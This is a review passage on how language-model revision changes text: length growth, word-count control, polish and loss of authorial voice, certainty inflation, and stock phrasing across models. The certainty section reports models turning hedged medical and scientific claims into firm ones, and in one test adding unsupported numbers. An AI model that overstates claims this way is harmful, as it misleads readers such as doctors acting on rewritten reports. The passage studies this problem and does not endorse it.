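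Models change the length of a text differently even when they get the same instruction and there is no judge. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) found that in one round of rewriting personal stories, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added nine sentences on average, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro removed four or five. Claude's sentences were also longer than those in the originals, which implies its versions were longer overall.

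### Asking for an exact number of words

A reviser might lengthen texts because nobody asked it to cut, or because it is bad at cutting. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the second possibility by replacing the judge with a program that counts words. The program gave the model the current length, the target length, the number of words to add or remove, and a list of any required phrases that were missing. Since this feedback was always correct and complete, any remaining error came from the reviser.

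Let W(y) be the number of words in draft y, y′ the revised draft and N the target. The requested change and the actual change are

c = N − W(y)

a = W(y′) − W(y)

and a perfect correction has a = c. If a text has 120 words and the target is 100, then c = −20. A model that returns 112 words has a = −8, so it has cut too little. One that returns 75 words has a = −45, which is the right direction but leaves the text further from the target than before.

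A response curve plots the median actual change in length against the requested change. The researchers kept each text fixed and varied only the target, asking for 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words more or fewer. They did this for ten open models, first with 24 texts and then with 48 others, and each model's two curves matched closely. Each test covered a single round.

The two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, barely responded to a range of requests to delete text. Instruction tuning (training to follow requests) changed the two models in different ways. The table covers requests to add and to delete text, on the second set of texts. Its columns overlap because an edit can go in the right direction and still overshoot.

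| Model | Right direction | Ended further from target | Word count unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 30.7% | 51.2% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 90.1% | 21.1% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 39.1% | 47.3% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, instruct | 47.4% | 14.2% | 49.8% |

Llama largely lost its reluctance to delete. Qwen made fewer harmful edits, but it left the word count unchanged even more often than before.

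A reviser that follows requests to add text more fully than requests to cut it could lengthen a text even if the judge had no preference about length. For example, if the judge asks for 50 more words in one round and 50 fewer in the next, and the reviser carries out 90% of each addition but only 30% of each deletion, the text gains 45 words and loses 15, growing by 30 words every two rounds. These numbers are invented, but a base model that ignores requests to delete would behave somewhat like this.

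Qwen3 32B, by contrast, sometimes deleted more and added less than requested, so the same judge could make its drafts shorter. Gemma 2 9B stayed fairly close to the requested change in both directions. Larger Qwen3 models weren't consistently more accurate than smaller ones. The tendency to delete too little is therefore a trait of particular models, and training can remove it.

### Eight chances to get it right

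In the main experiment, Jiang and colleagues gave 19 models up to eight revisions to reach an exact word count. The 480 tasks had targets between 10 and 500 words, and drafts also had to keep several required words or phrases. A draft one word too long counted as a failure. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of six models had completed by each stage.

| Model | First draft | 1 revision | 2 revisions | 4 revisions | 8 revisions |
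|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 32.4 | 63.0 | 96.0 | 99.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 42.4 | 71.8 | 90.6 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 | 25.1 | 48.0 | 77.0 | 96.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 12.5 | 25.8 | 56.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 26.3 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The 19 models averaged 42.2%. Newer models were not always better. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, easily beat Qwen3.7 Plus, from 2026. Even the best two models needed several rounds for most tasks, although the feedback included the exact number of words to add or remove.

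In about 85% of the failed runs, the model returned a draft identical to an earlier one, and 55% ended with the same draft three times in a row, even though the feedback still marked it as the wrong length. Deleting the earlier conversation helped two small models break out of such repeats. They produced new drafts more often, by 42 and 49 percentage points, but their success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points.

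For the strongest models, growth in length is mostly a result of how the loop is set up. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 can reach almost any length up to 500 words if they know the target and the current count. If their drafts keep growing in an ordinary loop, it is probably because the instruction or the judge rewards additions and nothing limits length. For many smaller models and some newer ones, poor control over length still partly explains the growth.

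Two things limit this conclusion. The response curves cover only small and medium-sized open models, so they don't show whether the strongest models lean toward adding text when a request contains no number. The test also checked only the word count and a few required phrases, nearly all single words. A model could pass after cutting the wrong sentence, which is worse in a fault report or a council memo than leaving in ten extra words.

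### What polish consists of

Polish consists of several changes that researchers can count separately, none of which is good or bad in itself. Compared with casual writing, polished prose usually has fewer contractions and first-person pronouns, longer words, a wider vocabulary, more commas and dashes, and a smaller share of function words such as "the", "of" and "but".

Van Nuenen measured 13 such features in 300 first-person stories, which averaged 244 words. The stories came from oral histories, Reddit posts, anonymous confessions on Facebook and a collection of written recollections. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story once under each of three prompts, producing 2,700 rewrites. The instructions were to improve the story while preserving its meaning, simply to rewrite it, or to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

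The study reports effect sizes as Cohen's d:

d = (average after − average before) / standard deviation

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For most features, the standard deviation measures how much the texts differ from one another. For contractions, first-person pronouns and emotion words, it measures how much the change varies from story to story, so those three values are not directly comparable with the rest. The table shows nine of the features under the plain request to improve, averaged over the three models.

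| Feature | Change | d |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary diversity | +52.7% | +1.59 |
| Word length | +8.5% | +1.50 |
| Commas | +66.6% | +1.40 |
| Dashes | +325.7% | +1.12 |
| Function words | −8.4% | −1.13 |
| Sentence length | +7.1% | +0.33 |
| Emotion words | +14.4% | +0.58 |
| First-person pronouns | −8.6% | −0.57 |
| Contractions | −31.4% | −0.48 |

Each of the 13 features moved in the same direction for all three models, but by different amounts. The average effect, ignoring direction, was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. Removing the word "improve" from the prompt barely changed the average across the models, which was 1.11 with the word and 1.16 without it. The models made these changes even without that word or a judge, so they polish text by default.

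The effect of revision also depended on the text's original style. Contractions fell sharply in the oral-history transcripts (d = −1.15) but hardly at all in the written recollections (d = −0.11), which had the fewest to begin with.

All three models' rewrites used a wider vocabulary than the original stories but were more predictable. Measured with GPT-2, an older model not used for the rewriting, average perplexity (lower means more predictable) fell from 22.8 to 17.7 for GPT-5.4's rewrites and by less for the other two models'. The models apparently replaced repeated words with different words that a reader would still expect.

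Any good human editor might make similar changes, so it helps to compare the two. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI revisions of 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the first drafts and the expert's comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

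When students revised, they typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. When asked for a general revision, the models used 40% to 60% fewer pronouns and 57% to 90% more adjectives. When asked for only minimal edits, they still used 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives. Students may revise less than they should, so their drafts aren't an ideal standard, but increasing adjectives by up to 87% is hard to reconcile with a request for minimal edits.

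### Asking the model to keep the voice

In van Nuenen's study, asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76, which is still close to a large effect. The instruction cut the increase in emotion words and word length by more than half, but it cut the loss of first-person pronouns and function words by only 10% to 15%. Contractions recovered, and GPT-5.4 and Claude used slightly more of them than the authors had.

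Van Nuenen infers that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes. Most of the figures fit this interpretation, except those for contractions.

Telling Claude to preserve the narrator's voice could also backfire. One narrator described messaging a stranger who seemed unhappy and feeling "the purest form of happiness" afterwards. Claude made this narrator sound more literary by adding a series of dramatic fragments, including "Even strangers. Maybe especially strangers." Claude's rewrites also varied less from one another under this prompt than under the plain one.

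### Who gains from polish

Polish can remove an obstacle for people writing in a second language. A researcher with good results may lose readers because of awkward English. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (Utami and Sasano, 2026) cites evidence that non-native English speakers use language models for writing more than native speakers do, as one would expect if the models help with the language barrier.

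Their own experiment shows that rewriting does more than correct errors. They trained a classifier to guess an author's native language from the abstract of a scientific paper, choosing among American English, British English and six other languages. The classifier was right 73% of the time on abstracts published up to 2015, but 48% of the time after GPT-4o rewrote them.

A Korean or Italian author may want GPT-4o to remove those traces, but the British authors had no foreign-language traces in their English. The classifier recognised 56% of the British abstracts before the rewriting and only 11% afterwards, while it recognised slightly more of the American ones. GPT-4o evidently moved the text toward American English, which changes the dialect without improving the writing.

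Language models did not start this trend. On unrewritten abstracts, the classifier's accuracy fell from 73% for those published up to 2015 to 65% for those from 2016–2022, when neural machine translation was widely available. The further drop to 63% for 2023–2025 could be due to chance. The researchers inferred native languages from names and affiliations, so some labels are probably wrong.

Informal features are often part of the appeal of personal narrative. One story in van Nuenen's collection describes a breakup in a long, breathless run of clauses that ends with "I can't stop crying". GPT-5.4 divided it into orderly sentences and changed the ending to "I cannot stop crying". The meaning is the same, but the narrator sounds much calmer.

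The rewrites also changed how people told their stories. Phrases of hindsight, such as "looking back", became more common (d = +0.49), as did abstract nouns (+0.58). Words like "because" became rarer (−0.47), as did clauses describing actions and perceptions (−0.31). The college essay's moral, which began with "looking back" and which GPT-3.5 kept extending, is an extreme case. Asking for the author's voice almost eliminated the decline in action and perception clauses, but hindsight phrases still became more common (+0.33).

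For an oral historian or an admissions officer, such changes remove evidence about the speaker. It is less clear how much ordinary readers would mind, because the study counted features of the stories and included no human readers.

Authors can notice that a text has lost their voice and still be satisfied with it. Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, some with access to a chatbot. Those who relied on it heavily rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote alone rated theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. The heavy users had the chatbot write much of the text, so the result may not apply to people who only ask for a revision. Still, it suggests that a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that a revision kept their voice.

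### Does polish build up over many rounds?

All of these measurements of polish come from a single rewrite or a single essay, so they can't show whether further rounds would add more. There is little evidence from longer loops. In the telephone-game experiments, models trained to follow instructions moved texts toward harder reading levels than base models did over 50 rounds, but reading difficulty is only one part of polish.

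The Gemini judge rated ten of the GPT-5.5 abstracts, and their average score for scientific style rose from 3.5 out of 5 for the originals to 4.1 after one round and 5.0 after ten. More than half of the gain came after the first round, although the later edits were much smaller, so a few late changes may have mattered a great deal. But the judge compared all three versions of each abstract and also gave every final version full marks for clarity and conciseness, so it may have given top scores to whichever version it ranked highest overall.

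## Confident tone

The last version of the bus-lane memo made a stronger claim than the original, although nobody had collected new bus times. Models often strengthen claims when people ask them only to reword a sentence, and judges tend to mark down the cautious wording that these edits remove.

### Certainty, truth and calibration

Writers can show how sure they are in several ways. "May" and "could" leave a claim open. "Suggests" and "appears" present evidence without treating the matter as settled, while "shows" and "proves" treat it as settled. Attribution, as in "according to the manufacturer", leaves responsibility for the claim with someone else. Linguists call wording that weakens a claim a hedge and wording that strengthens it, such as "undoubtedly", a booster.

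Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, give an example from a chest X-ray report. The radiologist saw extra empty space behind the breastbone and listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation among others. Qwen3 8B's paraphrase attributed the space to the disease outright. A doctor who read only the paraphrase might start treating the disease without considering the alternatives.

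The paraphrase might still be true, because whether the patient has the disease doesn't depend on how certain the wording sounds. Calibration differs from both expressed certainty and truth because it concerns how often someone is right at each level of confidence. A radiologist who calls a diagnosis 60% likely in a hundred cases is well calibrated if about 60 of those diagnoses are correct.

Strengthening every claim would spoil that radiologist's calibration, but it might improve the calibration of a radiologist who hedges too much. A model given only the sentence cannot distinguish between the two radiologists, and without new evidence about the patient, it has no grounds for a firmer diagnosis.

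### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem and colleagues define the change in certainty as

δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

where c is the certainty a text expresses, from 0 to 1. Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero. It has an upward part, where δ is positive, and a downward part, where δ is negative. If 30 rewrites in 100 sound more certain than their originals and 15 sound less certain, distortion is 45% and increases are twice as common as decreases. The upward part is certainty inflation.

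Nobody can measure c directly from a text, so GPT-5.4 mini compared each original with its rewrite, without knowing which was which. It chose from five answers, ranging from one text being clearly more certain to the other being clearly more certain. It saw each pair in both orders. If the two verdicts differed only in strength, the researchers used the weaker one. If the verdicts pointed in opposite directions, they counted the pair as unchanged.

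To check this method, 129 people each compared 20 pairs from a set of 240. They agreed only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the researchers compared each person with the average of the others. The rank correlation was 0.34 for a typical person and 0.47 for GPT-5.4 mini. The model therefore matches average opinion better than a typical annotator does, but it is better suited to estimating rates across hundreds of sentences than to judging a single one.

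The researchers also gave an earlier version of the model's prompt a harder test, using sentences they had deliberately rewritten to be more certain, less certain or equally certain. The model spotted 91 of 100 increases and 99 of 100 decreases. But in 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, it called the rewrite more certain nine times and less certain four times. Some of those 13 verdicts may be right, because human annotators also disagreed about such pairs. Even so, measurement error could account for part of the distortion that the study reports and part of its tilt toward greater certainty.

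### What five models did to hedged sentences

The main experiment used 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they sounded uncertain. Five models paraphrased both sets. They also rewrote the scientific findings as a New York Times journalist might and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. The last two columns of the table give the number of increases in certainty for every decrease.

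| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Science ratio | X-ray ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
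| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most models increased certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they decreased it. But Llama weakened X-ray sentences more often than it strengthened them.

The 75% figure includes many slight changes. When Belem and colleagues counted only clear ones, distortion in the news task fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%, although four of the five models still tended to add certainty. By the same measure, 23.9% of news versions written by people contained a change. Those writers may have known more about the research than one sentence contains, so the comparison with the models is rough.

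Hedged sentences have more room to gain certainty than confident ones, so any set of cautious texts could show a rise in certainty for that reason alone. The researchers therefore compared equal numbers of the most and least certain findings. Four of the models strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain findings, while decreases in the most certain ones ranged from 20% to 50%. Claude and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the already confident findings.

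Larger models still had the problem, but some lowered certainty more often than they raised it. In news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 altered certainty in 55.7% of findings, with more increases than decreases. GPT-5.4 altered it in 46.1% of findings, raising it in 15.1% and lowering it in about twice as many.

### Five rounds of paraphrasing

Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output for up to five rounds and compared every version with the original sentence. In the X-ray reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one round and 40% after five. Across the models, this share rose by 13 to 20 percentage points between the first and fifth rounds, while the share of sentences that had become less certain barely changed.

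One sentence first said "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs). Later versions said the effusions "may be present" and then that they "are present". The first change looks harmless, and a reader who compared each version only with the one before it might accept both. Sentences in these reports rarely reversed direction after becoming more certain than the original, but did so more often after becoming less certain.

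The later rounds still added less than the first. If every uninflated sentence had the same 20% chance of being inflated in each round, and none ever reverted, 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) would be inflated after five rounds. The actual figure for Claude was 40%, so apparently some sentences are less likely to be inflated than others, or some revert.

In the scientific findings, most of the change in certainty came in the first round, and the rates then levelled off. The text had not necessarily settled by then, because its wording can keep changing after its level of certainty stops changing.

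### Why hedges disappear

The X-ray sentences had 4.84 expressions of uncertainty per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings, so the models had more hedges to remove. This may explain why inflation kept growing in the X-ray sentences, but the two kinds of text differ in many other ways.

Hedges also add words, and shorter rewrites were more likely to sound certain. But compression can't be the whole explanation, because roughly 45% to 55% of several models' news rewrites still sounded more certain than the original when the two were within one word of the same length.

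A model might instead strengthen the claims it already supports. Belem and colleagues tested this by asking the models how far they supported each scientific claim, and found no meaningful relationship between those answers and the changes in certainty. Two other explanations remain untested. Models may have learned the habits of a genre, such as the confident verbs of science journalism. Or the training after basic text prediction may have taught them to sound decisive, because people and reward models rated decisive answers higher.

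Random sampling does not explain the distortion, which was 9% to 20% higher with greedy decoding. Most of the extra changes were increases. In the repeated translations by Mohamed and colleagues, lower temperatures slowed the loss of facts, so a setting that protects facts may not protect hedges.

Instructions helped somewhat. The researchers first told the models to preserve the meaning, then added an instruction not to invent anything, and finally one to preserve the degree of certainty. Together, the three instructions reduced distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% in scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewrites. In the paraphrases, increases and decreases in certainty became equally common, so the average bias disappeared, but two in five sentences still expressed a different degree of certainty from the original.

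Other instructions encourage models to overstate claims. In a preliminary test, *Paper Pilot* (2026) gave two models carefully hedged paragraphs, the data behind them, and a request to make the text "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". The models removed hedges or added unsupported numbers or comparisons in all 45 revisions. The paragraphs were synthetic, and the word "compelling" is close to a request for stronger claims. But even under rules that tied the text to its evidence, one model removed hedges 29 times and the other 11 times.

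### How judges treat doubt

None of these experiments put a judge in the loop. Separate tests show how judges respond to hedges. An early one was the EMBER benchmark, from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024). Its first part has 2,000 answers to factual questions, each in a plain version, one with a booster and one with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". The judge sees a reference answer and decides whether the given answer is correct. The second part has 823 instructions, each with one correct and one incorrect response, and the judge has to pick the correct one.

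Expressing doubt doesn't make a correct answer wrong, so it shouldn't change a judge's verdict. The table shows how often each judge accepted correct answers that GPT-4 wrote.

| Judge | Plain | With a booster | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
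| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Only GPT-4 Turbo accepted hedged answers more often than plain ones. Boosters didn't help with any judge, and plain wording did best with most of them. Judges like these would reward a reviser for deleting "I'm not sure" but not for adding "undoubtedly".

Hedges barely affected the human judges, whose accuracy on 100 of the factual questions was 87.3% for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. The judges had the reference answers, which made correctness easy to check, so the result may not apply to essays or reports.

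When the comparison had no answer key, the penalty for hedging could reverse a ranking. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, the figure fell to 22.8%.

All of these judges are now old, but later tests suggest similar bias. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had models score job interviews, and confident answers averaged 3.276, compared with 2.610 for hedged ones. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested for 12 biases, including a preference for assertive answers, and found that bias in general was still common among current judges.

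*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models and set out how a good one should rank answers:

r(C) ≥ r(C + U) ≥ r(I + U) ≥ r(I)

Hedging may slightly lower the reward for a correct answer, but it should raise the reward for an incorrect one because it warns the reader. The reward models instead preferred incorrect answers that were stated directly. Their accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. The researchers' own correction, which they call mechanistic reward shaping, reduced the bias in every model tested.

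The most recent test used whole scientific papers. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write a high-confidence and a low-confidence version of each of 504 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Six AI reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, consistently favored confident wording. However, the cautious versions differed from the originals far more than the confident ones did. The originals had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6. The reviewers could therefore have been mostly penalizing extremely heavy hedging.

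The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a Chinese open-weight model that scored its own answers against a rubric during training. The report concedes that this rubric "may favor responses that appear confident and assertive", even when the subject is ambiguous, and that the model may sometimes overstate certainty as a result. It gives two reasons: the rules prohibit disclaimers and hedging, and the rubric rewards a single, decisive answer. However, the two prohibitions printed in the appendix cover opening compliments and explanations of why an answer is good, not hedging. The report presents overstated certainty as a possible side effect of training and does not measure it.

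### Does a judge add to the inflation?

Revisers tend to inflate certainty without a judge, and judges tend to penalize hedges, so a judged loop should inflate certainty more than neutral rewriting does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviser inflates a particular claim in 20% of its drafts. A judge chooses between two independent drafts and prefers the more confident one 70% of the time when they differ. Both drafts inflate the claim 4% of the time, and exactly one does so 32% of the time. The chance that the winning draft inflates it is

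0.04 + 0.32 × 0.70 = 26.4%

compared with 20% if the judge had no preference.

This reasoning assumes that the judge dislikes the kind of hedge the text contains. Many of EMBER's hedges express the writer's doubt about an answer, while "may" and "suggests" in a scientific finding describe the strength of the evidence. The reasoning also assumes that the judge doesn't check drafts against the source or ask for more caution.

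Nobody appears to have tested the prediction directly, by putting the same texts through both neutral rewriting and judged revision, then comparing their certainty with the originals in every round. The closest experiment found the opposite effect. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. In one loop, a model reviewed a paragraph as a peer reviewer would and then revised it to address the criticism, for three rounds. In the other, it only polished the paragraph each time.

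The researchers counted ungrounded qualifications, meaning sentences that restrict or question a claim without support in the original paragraph. They also counted how many of the authors' claims the revision explicitly withdrew.

| Model and loop | Round 1, qualifications per 100 words | Round 2 | Round 3 | Claims withdrawn by round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, review | 1.87 | 1.61 | 1.67 | 17.4% |
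| GPT-6 Astra, polish | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, review | 1.42 | 1.62 | 1.44 | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, polish | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, review | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, polish | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.2% |

The self-review made all three models more cautious, mostly in the first round. This may be because the instructions prohibited new experiments, results and analyses, so the models could answer a complaint about weak evidence only by weakening the claim. Both measures count added caution and would miss a claim that became stronger, so the low figures for polishing don't show that it preserved certainty.

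Some of the caution was justified. Two doctoral students checked single-round rewrites by GPT-6 Astra against the full papers and found that most of the withdrawn claims had been overstated. Most of the added qualifications, however, were of no use to a careful reader.

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) also found more hedging after revision, in reports by teams of AI agents. Across 31 pairs of drafts, hedges became more frequent between drafts of the same report. In one of the three runs that reached a third draft, they rose from 2.43 per 1,000 words to 8.41 and then 9.40. The count came from a word list, which can't distinguish an honest warning from evasion.

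The two studies of AI reviewers are harder to reconcile. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that the reviewers favored confident wording, but Liao and colleagues found that the reviewers gave higher scores to rewrites that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns, and that scores fell when only the added qualifications were removed. The results may differ because the first study weakened the wording of existing claims throughout a paper, whereas the second added statements about what the results did not show. A judge might penalize "may improve" and still reward a sentence saying that the experiment had no control group. In that case, a revision loop could remove hedges from a paper's claims while adding disclaimers around them, and a single average of the text's certainty might show no change.

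## Stock phrasing and texts that grow alike

A phrase becomes stock only through repeated use, so a reader has to know other texts to recognize it, whereas they can see that a text is long, polished or confident from that text alone. Someone who had never read model prose might find nothing wrong with the last sentence of the bus-lane memo, about the vital role of transit infrastructure. Researchers therefore have to compare texts to measure stock phrasing, and the result depends on which texts they compare.

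### Repetition within a text and between texts

People who call AI writing repetitive may mean that a text repeats itself, that one model writes much the same thing in many texts, or that different models write alike. Each of these can happen without the others.

MTLD, a common measure of how varied a text's vocabulary is, is roughly the average number of words a text runs before repetition brings its share of distinct words below a fixed level. In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) compared the MTLD of emails, social posts, essays and workplace chat messages by 18 models with that of human writing from before ChatGPT. Every model had a more varied vocabulary than people did in all four kinds of writing. The comparison is fairest for email, where the texts were of similar length. The models' email scores ranged from 107 to 150, and people averaged 101.5.

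The same models repeated themselves a good deal from one text to the next. Roongta and colleagues gave each model 112 tasks, up to ten times each, and checked how often the first five words matched. Let p be the average share of a model's attempts at a task that begin with its most common opening, and n the number of attempts. The score is

T = 100 × (p − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

The subtraction is needed because p is 1/10 even when all ten openings differ. A model that starts seven out of ten emails the same way scores 67. Scores ranged from 24.8 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 91.2 for Mistral Large, with Claude Fable 5 at 65.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 72.3. Ignoring greetings and any headings lowered the scores by at most 8.7 points, so greetings explain little of the repetition. There is no human score for comparison, and a person who had to write the same email ten times might also start most of them the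 same way.

Comparing different models is harder. Researchers usually turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a separate model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The trouble is that any two answers to the same question share a topic, so they look alike by this measure whoever wrote them. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, corrected for this with three average distances: between answers to a question from the same model (D_same), between answers to it from different models (D_diff), and between answers picked at random across all questions and models (D_random). They combined them as

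N = (D_random − D_diff) / (D_random − D_same)

N is 1 when answers from two different models are no further apart than two answers from one model, and 0 when they are as far apart as random answers.

Qiu and colleagues applied this to 18 models, 279 open-ended questions and 25 measures of similarity. With embeddings, the distances were 0.101 within a model, 0.176 between models and 0.895 at random, so N is 0.719 / 0.794, or about 0.91. By that measure the models are nearly interchangeable. But they presented their similar answers differently, with N only 0.24 for the use of headings, 0.12 for how answers opened and 0.10 for how they closed.

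Embedding similarity also matches people's impressions only loosely. In a test with 90 pairs of answers, it correlated at 0.42 with human ratings of similarity in meaning, but at only 0.14 with ratings of similarity in form, which was not statistically significant. Several of the studies below rely on embeddings, so their results reflect what texts are about more than how they sound.

The trend over time also depends on whether one compares answers from the same model or from different models. Qiu and colleagues compared releases from five model families between 2024 and 2026. Where a measure changed significantly, answers from the same model usually became more alike (on 17 of 22 measures), while answers from different models usually became less alike (on 14 of 21). Embeddings were an exception and showed different models converging.

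### Phrases that models overuse

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, measured stock phrasing by how much more often a model uses a word or phrase than people do:

ρ(p) = f_model(p) / f_human(p)

Here f is the frequency of the pattern p in each body of text. In 2,000 pieces of fiction by Gemma 3 12B, the name Elara was 85,513 times as common as in human writing. The sequence "heart hammered ribs" was 1,192 times as common. (The count leaves out small words such as "against" and "his".)

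Such large ratios come partly from dividing by a number close to zero. If people use a name once in 100 million words and a model uses it 500 times in a million, the ratio is 50,000, although the name makes up only one in 2,000 of the model's words. The ratio measures how distinctive a phrase is, but plain counts are a better guide to how often readers will see it. One Mistral model, for example, produced "eyes never leaving" 102 times in response to 96 writing prompts.

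To find which patterns models have in common, Paech and colleagues listed the 120 words and 40 three-word sequences that each of 67 models overused most. For some of these patterns, the table gives the fraction of lists that included them.

| Word | Share of models | Sequence | Share of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| flickered | 98.5% | voice barely whisper | 68.7% |
| muttered | 82.1% | said voice low | 61.2% |
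| gaze | 80.6% | air thick scent | 49.3% |
| containment | 77.6% | took deep breath | 44.8% |
| addendum | 74.6% | smile playing lips | 43.3% |

"Flickered" was on the lists of all but one model. Most models' fiction also used "containment" and "addendum", which are odd words for fiction and probably came from the prompts. The prompts may also explain some of the other overlap. Apart from the shared words, the lists were similar within a model family but differed between families, so a list of phrases to avoid works best for the model it came from.

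All of this concerns fiction. In everyday writing, the best-known signs of AI text no longer help tell models apart, because most models no longer overuse them. Roongta and colleagues counted 17 set phrases and constructions and found that the typical model used "delve", "tapestry" and "hope this email finds you" no more often than people did. This doesn't establish that developers trained these words out, because the study included no older models and its tasks gave little occasion for a word like "tapestry".

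The em dash was the exception: models used between 1.5 and 16.5 per 1,000 words, while no human collection had more than 0.041. But those collections include old Enron emails and tweets from around 2009, whose writers rarely typed the character, so part of the gap comes from when and how the texts were typed.

Readers object to faults that deleting stock words such as "delve" would not fix. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts, including writers, linguists and philosophers, what makes a text "slop", the popular word for low-quality AI writing. Three professional copy-editors then marked faults in news articles and short answers to questions, and judged whether each text was slop overall. Irrelevant material, low information density and an unsuitable tone best predicted that judgment. In the short answers, factual errors and poor structure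 mattered most.

The passages that any two copy-editors highlighted overlapped by 64% to 80%, but the copy-editors agreed on whether a text was slop overall only about as often as they would by chance. That makes slop a poor target for a judge in a revision loop. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini, given the same written guide as the copy-editors, caught only 8% to 12% of the texts that people had labeled slop. Low human agreement limits how well any judge could do, but these models also used the label far too rarely, on 3% to 8% of texts compared with 34% for people. A judge that flags so few texts would seldom lead a reviser to remove anything.

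### What happens when a name is off limits

If a reviser can't use one stock phrase, it may settle on another. The clearest test used character names, which are easy to count. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages. Their measure of repetition is the probability that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name:

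SR = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where cᵢ is the number of characters with name i and N is the number of characters in all. If four characters out of ten have the name Elara and the other six all have different names, SR is 12/90, or 13%. Suppose that a ban on Elara turns all four into Hemlocks. A count of banned names would fall to zero, but SR would still be 13%.

When the researchers told each model not to use the 20 names it used most, other names became common instead. Gemma 3 27B, for example, used Hemlock 44 times. The share of characters in English stories whose first name appears in official US records fell from 52% to 20%, because the models used more invented names.

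Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect, since squeezing one part makes another bulge, and conclude that a ban moves repetition instead of removing it. Their figures support a milder conclusion, that the ban removed much more repetition than it added. Averaged over 19 models, SR fell from 7.3% to 1.6% under the ban. Repetition of the old favorites dropped from 7.0% to 0.2%, while repetition of other names rose from about 0.3% to 1.4%. The exception is the 20th model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose SR rose from 2.8% to 8.1%. It rarely named its characters until it received the list, after which it used Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times.

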